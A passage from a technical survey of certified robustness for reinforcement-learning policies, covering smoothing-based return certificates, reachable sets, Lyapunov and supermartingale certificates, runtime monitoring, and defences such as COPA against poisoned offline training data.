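ReCePS can also certify against an adversary who changes a limited number of actions, by adding noise to the actions. For Cartpole, which has two actions, Mu and colleagues made the policy take the worse one with a fixed probability, 0.16 or 0.3, during both training and testing. They used Rényi divergence, another way to compare distributions, to measure the effect of attacks that changed up to ten actions.

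With two actions, randomly swapping them works like the random bit flips in the section on discrete observations, and the same grouping argument gives an exact worst case. Suppose the policy succeeds in 95% of episodes despite the swaps, and the adversary changes one action. The guaranteed success rate is 74% with a swap probability of 0.16 and 88% with 0.3. More swapping strengthens the guarantee for a given success rate, but makes a 95% success rate harder to reach.

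The random swap must come after the adversary's change. If the adversary controls the motor and can override the final action, the noise provides no protection.

### Risk-averse returns

Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to risk-averse returns, using the exponential utility from the first section, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]$ with $\beta < 0$. Lowering this utility means raising the average of $e^{\beta G}$, so they replace $G$ with $-e^{\beta G}$ in the optimization problem from ReCePS and convert the answer back to the exponential utility.

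For the cart in the table, $\beta = -0.1$ gives a utility of 15.4 under noise alone. In the worst case at $B = \sigma$, the cart earns 20 in 44% of episodes, 10 in 30% and 0 in 26%, and the utility is 8.4. This is lower than the guaranteed expected return of 11.8 because the utility gives more weight to the episodes that earn nothing.

Li and colleagues describe the attack on the first observation as an assumption and justify it by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. This reasoning would not be enough by itself, because an adversary could do more damage by waiting. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues covers this case because it bounds the probability of every event under any adaptive attack with the same $\ell_2$ budget.

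Their hockey-stick formula has a more serious problem. The printed term is $\log\theta/(2\epsilon)$, where $\theta$ plays the role of $\lambda$, but the correct term for Gaussian noise is $\sigma\log\theta/\epsilon$. The two are equal only if $\sigma = 0.5$ or $\theta = 1$. Otherwise the printed formula's bound on the divergence is too small, and a certificate based on it could be false. Li and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.05$ for Lunar Lander, 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for a machine-replacement problem, so anyone who relies on the first two sets of $\ell_2$ results should check whether the code uses the printed formula.

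All three tests had discrete actions. Li and colleagues trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion, then certified each one for several values of $\beta$. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified returns, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average, and the improvement was clearest for large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

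The machine-replacement problem suggests why. A machine wears out at random, and at each step the policy either repairs it at a cost of 2 or waits. If the machine reaches the last stage of wear, the repair costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of a badly worn machine still leads to a repair. A policy that is too risk-averse makes so many unnecessary repairs that the certified return falls.

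The table shows what each proof covers.

| Certificate | Random transitions | Adaptive adversary | Actions in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRe | Yes | Not in the original proof; yes with the adaptive lemma | Either |
| Policy smoothing | Yes | Yes | Either |
| ReCePS, altered observations | Yes | Yes, through the adaptive lemma | Either |
| Risk-averse extension | Yes | Proved only for the first observation; yes with the adaptive lemma | Either |

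### Training for the certificate

A certified return cannot exceed the policy's return under noise, so a policy that performs badly with noisy observations cannot get a good certificate. The low returns that Sun and colleagues found in earlier smoothed policies therefore also limit those policies' certificates. Kumar and colleagues already trained with noise, but that alone may not be enough to keep returns high under noise.

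S-DQN keeps an already trained Q-network and trains only the denoiser in front of it, using two penalties. The first is the squared difference between the denoised and true observations. The second is the usual Q-learning error, with the current Q-value computed from the denoised observation and the target from clean ones. The second penalty matters because a denoised image can look almost right but lack a detail the policy needs, such as the ball in Pong. S-PPO needs no denoiser because PPO policies tolerate noise better.

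Sun and colleagues report that S-DQN's average reward under the strongest attacks was 2.52 times that of the best earlier smoothed policies, and S-PPO's was 1.80 times. Compared with the best robust policies without smoothing, the factors were 2.70 for S-DQN and 1.58 for S-PPO. All of these factors compare measured rewards, not guaranteed ones.

Sun and colleagues also give a percentile bound on the return, with the same formula as GRe. It applies when the policy receives one noisy copy of each observation. S-DQN's vote and S-PPO's median use many copies, and their certificates for single decisions depend on having them. The two kinds of certificate therefore cover different policies, even with the same network. The episode theorem can be applied to a policy that receives 100 copies, but the adversary's shift appears in all of them, so its total length is ten times as large, which has the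 same effect as dividing $\sigma$ by ten.

CAMP, by Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, trains a Q-network specifically to have a large certified radius. The usual way to find the largest budget that still guarantees a target return $\xi$ is to try different budgets, which gives no gradient for training. Wang and colleagues derive a simpler formula from the lowest sampled return $r_1$, if it is positive. The expected return stays at or above $\xi$ for every episode budget up to

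$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(P_1) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\xi}{r_1}\right)\right],$$

where $P_1$ is a lower confidence limit on the probability of a return of at least $r_1$. If the lowest of 10,000 returns is 10, $P_1$ is about 0.986, and a target of 5 gives a radius of $2.2\sigma$. The formula counts every episode as if it earned only $r_1$, so a single episode with a return of zero makes it useless.

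This radius still has no useful gradient, so CAMP replaces it with a loss based on the certified radii of single decisions. Adding that loss directly to Q-learning can distort the scores and make training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore train a reference network by ordinary Q-learning, and train the network they will deploy to choose the same actions while increasing its radii. They report certified expected returns up to twice those of policies trained by other methods.

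CAMP can train only policies with discrete actions, because its loss requires a best action and a runner-up, which continuous action spaces do not have. The certificate comes from policy smoothing, which works for both discrete and continuous actions. A Mountain Car policy can therefore get the same kind of certificate as a Cartpole policy, but it has to be trained with another method, such as S-PPO or DDPG with noisy observations.

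An error in CAMP's training loss could lead to a worse policy but not a false certificate, because the certificate depends only on returns from new episodes run after training. The choice of $\sigma$ should also be kept separate from certification. Wu and colleagues tried up to 12 noise levels per game and suggest picking the one with the highest bound for the expected budget. Picking the highest of 12 estimates favours lucky samples, so the chosen policy needs new episodes for its final certificate.

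## Certifying safety in continuous state spaces

Smoothing uses only the returns of sampled episodes, so it cannot show whether sensing errors fade or accumulate. Determining which happens requires a proof that covers the policy and the dynamics together. When there are infinitely many states, the proof must handle whole regions of them at once, which requires equations for the dynamics, either known in advance or learned from data.

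### Reachable sets

When the dynamics are deterministic, a program can start with the set of possible initial states and compute a set containing every state the system could occupy after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of the first $H$ sets overlaps the unsafe region, the policy is safe for $H$ steps. As with bound propagation, the sets may be larger than necessary, so an overlap does not prove that the policy is unsafe.

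The cart from the earlier example reads its position with an error of up to 0.3 and moves by $-0.5\,o$. If it starts at the centre, it stays within 0.3 metres of it, but plain interval arithmetic cannot show this. If the position lies between $-r$ and $r$, the command lies between $-(0.5r+0.15)$ and $0.5r+0.15$, and adding the two intervals gives a new half-width of $1.5r+0.15$. This interval is too wide because it combines the rightmost position with the command for the leftmost one. Over the first five steps, the half-width grows to 0.15, 0.38, 0.71, 1.21 and 1.71 metres, with the motor's limit of 0.5 slowing the growth from the fourth step. At step 6 it is 2.21 metres, which is beyond the end of the track, so the method proves safety for only five steps even though the policy is always safe.

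Writing the command as a function of the position removes this error, since $x - 0.5(x+\delta) = 0.5x - 0.5\delta$. For a neural network, linear bounds like CARRL's keep part of that dependence. With several state variables, the shape of the set also matters. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step, the true set never grows. But if the set is replaced after each step by the smallest upright box around it, the box widens by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time and is 32 times too wide after ten steps. More flexible shapes, or many small boxes, reduce this growth but take more computation.

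### CAROL: certified returns from a learned model

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses reachable sets to bound the return when both states and actions are continuous. Its method, CAROL, learns a neural network model of the environment and trains the policy to have a high bound in that model. CAROL assumes that the next state is a deterministic function of the state and action, plus noise that depends on neither.

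1. Draw a starting state and the noise for every step of the episode.
2. With the noise fixed, compute intervals that contain every reading the adversary may present, every action that could follow, and every resulting state and reward.
3. Widen each predicted state by $\varepsilon_E$, an allowance for the model's error.
4. Add up the lowest possible rewards, and average the totals over many draws.

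In their example, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals its reading of the state, and the next state is $s + a$ plus noise with mean zero. The reward is $s + a$, and readings may be off by up to 0.5. Without an attack, the expected return over two steps is 6. Under attack but without noise, the first reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 2.5 and 5.5, so the return is at least 4. An adversary who subtracts 0.5 from both readings reduces the return to exactly 4. In general the bound can be too low, partly because fixing the noise first lets the adversary plan as if it knew all the future noise.

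The learned model makes the guarantee conditional. Yang and colleagues assume that, for any state and action, the model's prediction is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. The true worst-case return $R$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\ge\; \hat{R} - \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}}{\delta N}} - \left(1-(1-\delta_E)^H\right)C,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average of $N$ sampled bounds, Var is their variance and $C$ is a constant. The square root accounts for sampling error. With 25 samples and 95% confidence, it equals 0.89 standard deviations. The last term accounts for the chance that the model is wrong by more than $\varepsilon_E$ at some step. Yang and colleagues used $1-\delta_E = 0.9$ in their experiments, so the factor in front of $C$ is 0.65 at 10 steps and 0.88 at 20. The certified returns they report are the averages $\hat{R}$,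 before either deduction. The assumption about the model must also hold in states that only an attack produces, and data from ordinary episodes gives little information about those.

CAROL was tested on four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Training used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.05 or 0.075, but certification used a budget of only 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Even so, CAROL gave no good bound for Ant at a horizon of 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20. Episodes in these tasks normally last up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's bounds were still better than those for policies trained with ordinary model-based training, RadialRL, or the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues.

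CAROL's policies also performed well in uncertified tests with attacks at the full training budget. CAROL scored 5,362 in Ant, where the ordinary model-based policy scored 406, and 3,962 in HalfCheetah, where the ordinary policy scored 2,315.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachable set must be recalculated at every step, and each calculation adds error. The alternative is to find a function of the state that satisfies conditions on a single step that imply a guarantee for every later step. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the conditions a proof rule and the function a certificate.

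A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a resting point $x^*$. Let $F(x, a)$ be the next state, and let $D$ be a region around $x^*$. The continuous function $V$ must satisfy two conditions:

- $V(x^*) = 0$, and $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else in $D$.
- $V(F(x,\pi(x))) < V(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ other than $x^*$.

If the policy and dynamics are continuous and $D$ is a closed, bounded set of the form $V(x) \le c$, every trajectory that starts in $D$ stays there and converges to $x^*$. For the cart with correct readings, $V(x) = |x|$ works on the whole track.

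A barrier function proves that the system never enters an unsafe region, without showing where it ends up. The function $B$ must satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(F(x,\pi(x+\delta))) \le 0$ for every permitted false reading $\delta$.

The proof is by induction. $B$ is not positive at the start, no step can make it positive, and it is positive at every unsafe state. For the cart with reading errors of up to 0.3, $B(x) = |x| - 0.3$ satisfies the third condition, because a cart within 0.3 metres of the centre is still within $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.3$ metres after the next step. This calculation therefore covers an episode of any length, whereas plain intervals failed after five steps. The cart that cancels a reported wind has no barrier function, because an adversary can drive it off the track.

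### When the next state is random

Now let the readings be correct, but let a gust of wind with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres push the cart at each step. Wherever the cart is, some gusts push it outwards, so neither $|x|$ nor any similar function falls every time. It can still fall on average. From position $x$, the expected square of the next position is $0.25x^2 + 0.01$, which is less than $x^2$ whenever the cart is more than 0.12 metres from the centre. (Beyond 1 metre the motor reaches its limit, but the expected square still falls.)

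An average does not confine the cart as a barrier function does, so the guarantee becomes a probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It certifies that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $p$. The continuous function $V$ must satisfy four conditions:

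1. $V(x) \ge 0$ everywhere.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, the expected value of $V$ at the next state is at most $V(x) - \epsilon$, for every $x$ outside the target with $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

For $p = 0.95$, the threshold in the third condition is 20. The bound follows from a process $X_t$ that equals $V$ at step $t$ of an episode until the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches 20, whichever happens first. After that, $X_t$ stays at 0 if the system reached the target and at 20 otherwise. By the fourth condition, the expected value of $X_t$ never rises, so $\mathbb{E}[X_t] \le X_0 \le 1$ at every step. If $q_t$ is the probability that $X_t$ has frozen at 20 by step $t$, then $\mathbb{E}[X_t] \ge 20\,q_t$, because $X_t$ is never negative. So $q_t \le 1/20$ for every $t$, and the system enters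 the unsafe set before the target with probability at most 5%.

The $\epsilon$ ensures that the process eventually stops. The expected value of $X_t$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ for each step before then and cannot fall below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most $1/\epsilon$. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%.

Suppose the windy cart starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and its target is the region within 0.2 metres of the centre. The function $V(x) = 4x^2$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 16 off the track. Its expected value falls by at least 0.08 per step outside the target, so the cart reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/16 = 93.75\%$, in at most 12.5 steps on average. The true probability is almost 100%. A steeper function, $16x^4$, also satisfies the fourth condition and reaches 256 at the edge, which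 raises the guarantee to 99.6%.

### Variants of the conditions

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a multiplicative version, in which the expected next value is at most $\gamma V(x)$ for some $\gamma < 1$, and $V$ is at least some $\delta > 0$ outside the target. This also bounds the time taken, because the chance that the system has neither reached the target nor crossed the threshold after $n$ steps is at most $\gamma^n/\delta$. For the cart with $V = 4x^2$, $\gamma = 0.57$ and $\delta = 0.16$ satisfy these conditions, so the chance that the cart has done neither after 10 steps is at most 2.3%.

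Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare such conditions in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. They note that requiring a proof of staying safe forever can be too strict. With Gaussian wind, a cart on a finite track eventually leaves it with probability one, even if it almost always reaches its target first. They also discuss a condition that is exact if the system is certain to eventually leave the region between start and target, either by reaching the target or by becoming unsafe. The function $v$ must be at least $p$ at the start, at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in the unsafe region, and its expected value must not decrease while the system is in the region between start and target. Such a function exists exactly when the reach-avoid probability is at least $p$, since that probability, as a function of the state, meets these requirements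 itself. Any gap between the certified bound and the true probability then comes from how $v$ is searched for and checked.

Some certificates for a fixed horizon of $H$ steps allow the expected value of $V$ to rise by up to $c$ per step. If $V$ is at least $\lambda$ on unsafe states, the probability of failure within $H$ steps is at most $(V(x_0) + cH)/\lambda$. For the cart, the expected value of $4x^2$ rises by at most 0.04 per step, and $4x^2$ is at least 16 off the track. A cart that starts at the centre therefore leaves the track within 20 steps with probability at most $0.8/16 = 5\%$.

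### Training a certificate and checking it

For most systems nobody can guess a certificate, so Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to serve as one. They first train a policy with PPO, then run a loop.

1. *Train.* Adjust the certificate network, and usually the policy too, to reduce violations of the second, third and fourth conditions at a collection of sample states. The output layer of the network already makes it non-negative. A further penalty discourages steep networks.
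2. *Check the start and unsafe sets.* Divide the state space into cells, and use interval bounds on the network to test the second and third conditions over whole cells.
3. *Check the expected fall.* Test a stricter version of the fourth condition at one point of each relevant cell, with a margin that covers all the other points.
4. *Add counterexamples.* Put any states that fail into the training collection, make the grid finer, and train again. If nothing fails, the certificate is proved.

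The margin in step 3 comes from Lipschitz constants. Let every state in a cell lie within distance $\tau$ of the tested point $\tilde{x}$, and let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from $\tilde{x}$ to another state in the cell changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It also changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the value there by at most $L_V L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The check is therefore

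$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{next state from } \tilde{x})\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

When $V$ is a neural network, its expectation over the noise has no convenient formula. The verifier therefore divides the range of the noise into cells, finds an upper bound on $V$ for each cell, multiplies it by the cell's probability, and adds up the results. The sum is an upper bound on the expectation, which keeps the final certificate sound. Training estimates the expectation from random noise samples instead, but an error in this estimate can only cause the verifier's check to fail.

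A steeper certificate needs a finer grid. For the cart, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, so $K = 2.5L_V$. If $4x^2$ stops rising at the edge of the track, its steepest slope is 16 and $K$ is 40. The smallest fall is 0.08, so $\tau$ must be below 0.002, which requires about 1,000 cells. Using $16x^4$ raises the guarantee from 93.75% to 99.6%, but its steepest slope is 512 and its smallest fall is 0.0096, so the check needs about 270,000 cells, 270 times as many.

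The number of state variables matters even more. A square with sides of length 2 contains 40,000 cells of width 0.01, while the corresponding region with four variables contains 1.6 billion. In the $\ell_1$ norm that these checks use, the corners of a four-dimensional cell are also twice as far from its centre as those of a two-dimensional cell of the same width. Keeping the same $\tau$ therefore requires halving the width, which gives 25.6 billion cells.

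The published method covers random disturbances but no adversary. Enlarging the margin extends it to false readings. If these can change the action by at most $\eta$ (a bound of the kind described earlier), they can raise the next value by at most $L_V L_f \eta$. Subtracting this from the right-hand side restores the proof, even for an adversary who adapts to the past. The result is cautious because it uses global constants. For the cart and $4x^2$, it allows reading errors of less than 0.01 metres however fine the grid, while a direct calculation shows that errors of 0.14 metres are harmless.

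### Logarithmic certificates and the experiments

A reach-avoid supermartingale must rise from 1 to $1/(1-p)$ between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If they are 1 unit apart and $p$ is 99.9999%, its slope must be at least 999,999 somewhere. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The network then has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. The fourth condition becomes

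$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(\text{next state})}\big] \le V(x) - \epsilon.$$

This average gives more weight to bad outcomes, so the condition is harder to satisfy for a given $V$, but the smaller slope more than makes up for it. In one example, the logarithmic check works with cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies stretch factors as if the most sensitive input always fed the most influential neuron. They instead weight each neuron by its effect on the output, and use the fact that a ReLU is the average of $x$ and $|x|$. In a small example, these changes reduce the constant from 10 to 4. Their verifier also splits a cell only if it fails and a smaller cell could pass.

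The table shows the highest probability of reaching the target safely that each method verified.

| Task | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% |
| Triple integrator | 3 | Not tested | 99.9999% |
| Planar robot | 3 | Not tested | 99.99% |
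| Four-variable task | 4 | Not tested | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs |

Badings and colleagues needed less than three minutes on average for each task with two variables, under ten for those with three, and up to 90 for the one with four. Both improvements mattered, since on a harder layout of the linear system, logarithms alone reached only 99% and better Lipschitz constants alone verified nothing, even at 80%.

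A verified failure probability of one in a million depends on the model, because the proof takes the dynamics and noise distribution as given. If the model's estimate of how often extreme gusts occur is slightly wrong, the true probability could differ from the verified one by far more than the stated precision implies.

The certified policy also usually differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three policies that had been trained only briefly. The loop failed on all three tasks when the policies were held fixed. When it could also change the policies, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

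### Replacing the state space with a finite model

Cells can also serve as the states of a finite model. For each pair of cells, one computes the lowest and highest probability of reaching the second cell from any point in the first. If the windy cart is between 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the centre, its average next position is between 0.2 and 0.25. The probability that it lands between 0.2 and 0.3 is then between 34.1% and 38.3%, depending on where it starts. These ranges form an interval Markov chain, which interval policy evaluation solves as in the finite case. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) proves that the resulting probability bounds also hold for the continuous system.

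Other versions compute only the quantities needed for a safety bound. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) derives upper limits on the probability of moving from one cell to another. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses interval arithmetic to follow sets of states under a learned policy over a finite horizon. Where the policy might take different actions within one set, the finite model treats the outcome as an opponent's choice, so the model's highest failure probability is an upper limit on the real one.

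This approach requires no search for a certificate, and an interval model gives both a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds are 70% and 75%, the policy definitely misses a target of 90%, whereas a failed search for a certificate would not show whether the policy meets the target. However, a model with 40,000 cells can have 1.6 billion transitions, while the grid check tests each cell only once. The finite model also allows the opponent to move the system to the worst point of its cell at every step. The error therefore accumulates, and Žikelić and colleagues note that longer horizons need more cells.

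### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already trains a value function, which predicts later rewards from the state. Abate and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reward, this function gives a supermartingale certificate.

Suppose the cart should return to the centre infinitely often. Give it a reward of 1 whenever it is at the centre and 0 elsewhere. Away from the centre there is no immediate reward, so the value $V^\pi(x)$ equals $\gamma$ times the expected value at the next state. The expected next value is therefore $V^\pi(x)/\gamma$, which is larger than $V^\pi(x)$. Since no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the function

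$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(x)$$

is never negative and falls on average until the cart reaches the centre.

The theorem covers any requirement of the form "if the system visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often". Combinations of such requirements can express everything in linear temporal logic. The reward is 1 in $B$ and in states from which the system can never again enter $A$ or $B$. The policy must reach these rewarded states with probability one, and the expected time to reach them from any state in $A$ outside $B$ must be at most some number $\bar{H}$. $W$ then falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar{H}-1}$ per step in that part of $A$. The result holds for finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces.

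The experiments use only a finite grid world, where Abate and colleagues computed exact value functions by solving the equations and confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with the model checker PRISM. In a continuous space, a network would only approximate the value function, and the result would still need a check over the whole space. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar{H} = 20$, the guaranteed decrease is 0.0083, while values can be as high as 100. Approximation errors of 0.005 in opposite directions at neighbouring states could cancel this decrease.

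The conditions can also exclude systems that satisfy the requirement. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino that lends money without limit. Gamblers bet on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavourable one while in debt. With probability one, a gambler eventually falls into debt for good. However, recovery is possible from every state of debt, so with $A$ as the solvent states and $B$ empty, the rewarded set is also empty and the theorem does not apply. Abate and Ichtchenko give rules that are complete for countably infinite state spaces, meaning that every system that satisfies such a requirement with probability one has a certificate. When a requirement holds with lower probability, their certificates come arbitrarily close to the true probability. They also show how to break such a requirement into simpler ones on any state space, but a complete rule for continuous spaces would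 need a complete rule for the simpler ones.

### Unknown parameters

A certificate for one wind distribution does not cover another. If the average wind is unknown but constant, it can be added to the state as a variable $u$. The starting set then includes every permitted value of $u$, and a single certificate $V(x,u)$ covers them all. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) develop this idea in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*.

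In the running example, the state starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. At each step it changes by $a + u_1 + u_2 w$, where the action $a$ is between 0 and 0.6, the noise $w$ is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25, and the unknown parameters $u_1$ and $u_2$ are between −1 and 1. The average change is $a + u_1 - 0.25u_2$. If $u_1 = -1$, this average is negative for every permitted action and every $u_2$, so no policy can succeed with the required probability. If both parameters are 0, the largest action raises the state by 0.6 at every step. The method therefore divides the square of possible $(u_1, u_2)$ values into a region where the guarantee holds, a region where it fails, and an undecided region that shrinks as the division gets finer.

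They tested their algorithms, which handle polynomial dynamics, policies and certificates, on random walks. With the grid check for neural networks, each unknown parameter would add a dimension, so at 200 cells per dimension it would multiply the number of cells by 200. Their policies may also depend on the parameters, which is useful only if the controller can measure them. If an already trained policy does not depend on the parameters $u$, its certificate still may.

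### Monitoring a certificate in use

If the parameters can drift or the model is wrong, the certificate can be tested during operation. A single step is not enough, because a valid supermartingale often rises by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting scheme to combine evidence from many steps. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda W$. The score $W$ is never below −1, and it is positive if the change in the certificate's value exceeds the allowed average. If the certificate is valid, no strategy can increase the wealth on average. The wealth is then a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, so by the same argument as before, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An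 alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

In one example, a robot climbs a hill and slips back with probability 1/4 at each step. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If the slip probability rises to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

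Smaller changes take much longer to detect. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller by 20%, all their monitors raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. With a 5% reduction, the certificate was invalid at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. In a heating system that lost 8% of its heating power, the certificate failed in only part of the state space. A monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states detected the failure in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while two monitors that ignored how close the states were detected it in none.

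They also changed the dynamics for 16 learned controllers with logarithmic certificates. The location-based monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other two in about 11%. An alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies, but the policy may still be safe. The monitor must receive the true state, so an adversary who falsifies its readings could trigger a false alarm or prevent a real one.

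## Certifying against corrupted training data

The certificates so far apply to a policy that is already trained, but an adversary who can alter the training data can change the policy. This threat matters most in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded episodes without letting it act in the environment. Offline training suits medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous, but the recordings often come from unchecked outside sources.

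Each recorded step, called a transition, contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from one episode. An adversary could add trajectories in which driving the cart off the track earns a high reward.

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) defends against corruption by giving more weight to trajectories that resemble those in a small vetted set. Attacks are also improving. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that earlier attacks were inefficient because they rigidly limited each local change, and that current offline algorithms are fragile against attacks without those limits.

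### Changed trajectories and changed transitions

Liu and colleagues distinguish two budgets for the adversary. If the adversary interferes during data collection, the budget counts changed trajectories and allows any number of changes within each, because one changed step can affect everything that follows. If the adversary edits the records afterwards, the budget counts changed transitions.

A certificate for 10 altered trajectories also covers any 10 altered transitions, because those transitions lie in at most 10 trajectories. Converting in the other direction gives a weak guarantee. If each episode has 1,000 steps, a certificate for 999 altered transitions does not cover even one completely rewritten trajectory.

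Papers also count replacements differently. Liu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as one change, while *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts it as two, one removal and one addition.

### COPA: one vote for each part of the data

COPA limits the influence of each trajectory by letting it affect only one of many policies.

1. Compute a number from the contents of each trajectory, such as the sum of all its pixel values, and use the remainder after division by $u$ to assign it to one of $u$ parts.
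2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. At each state, let the $u$ policies vote, and take the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions settles ties.

Each trajectory's assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, so adding or removing one changes only one part of the data and at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory can change two votes, because the new one may be assigned to a different part.

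Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning action $a$. Each changed vote can take one vote from $a$ and give it to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. The action therefore stays the same for up to

$$\bar{K} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \ne a}\left(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ is 1 if $a'$ would win a tie against $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 policies for the gridded cart cast 34 votes for left, 12 for stay and 4 for right, and left wins ties. Then $\bar{K} = 11$. Eleven changes can produce a tie at 23, which left still wins, and a twelfth can reverse the decision. If an adversary replaces trajectories instead of only adding or removing them, the same margin covers five replacements.

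This certificate is sound and involves no sampling, but it requires reproducible training. Otherwise, a new random seed or variation in the hardware's arithmetic can make retraining on an untouched part of the data produce a different policy, which can change votes the adversary never influenced.

With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to more than 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves less data to train each policy.

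### Borrowing votes from earlier steps

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes from several recent states. In their example, six policies split three to three at the current state, so a single changed vote can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, so corrupting any two policies cannot change the decision.

Counting earlier votes assumes that a good action usually stays good for several steps. This is true in Freeway, where the chicken mostly walks forward, but not in Breakout, where the paddle must keep changing direction to hit the ball. With 50 policies trained by deep Q-learning, the returns without corruption were as follows.

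| Environment | One policy trained on all the data | Vote at the current state | Votes over four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

When the policies voted only at the current state, they tolerated an average of 16.8 changes per decision in Freeway, 2.1 in Breakout and 7.2 in Highway. The extra votes raised the Freeway average only to 17.2 and lowered the other two. Voting is also slow because every policy has to run at every step. A Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps took 2.5 seconds with a single network and 79 seconds with 50 policies and a voting window that adapted at each step.

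### Why COPA's return bound is limited

COPA bounds the return with the same kind of tree search as LoRE, with the number of changes as the budget. At each state, the search needs a list of the actions that $K$ changed votes could produce.

The list of actions that the adversary could make win depends on the votes for every action, not only on how far each one trails the winner. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, and the adversary can change five. Moving five votes from the first action to the third would put the third ahead of the first by 6 to 5, but the second would still have 9. To win with 6 votes, the third action needs both rivals to fall to 5, which takes nine changes. COPA's rule accounts for all rivals at once and gives the exact list for votes at a single state. With votes from several states, finding the shortest valid list is NP-complete, so the search uses a list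 that may be longer than necessary.

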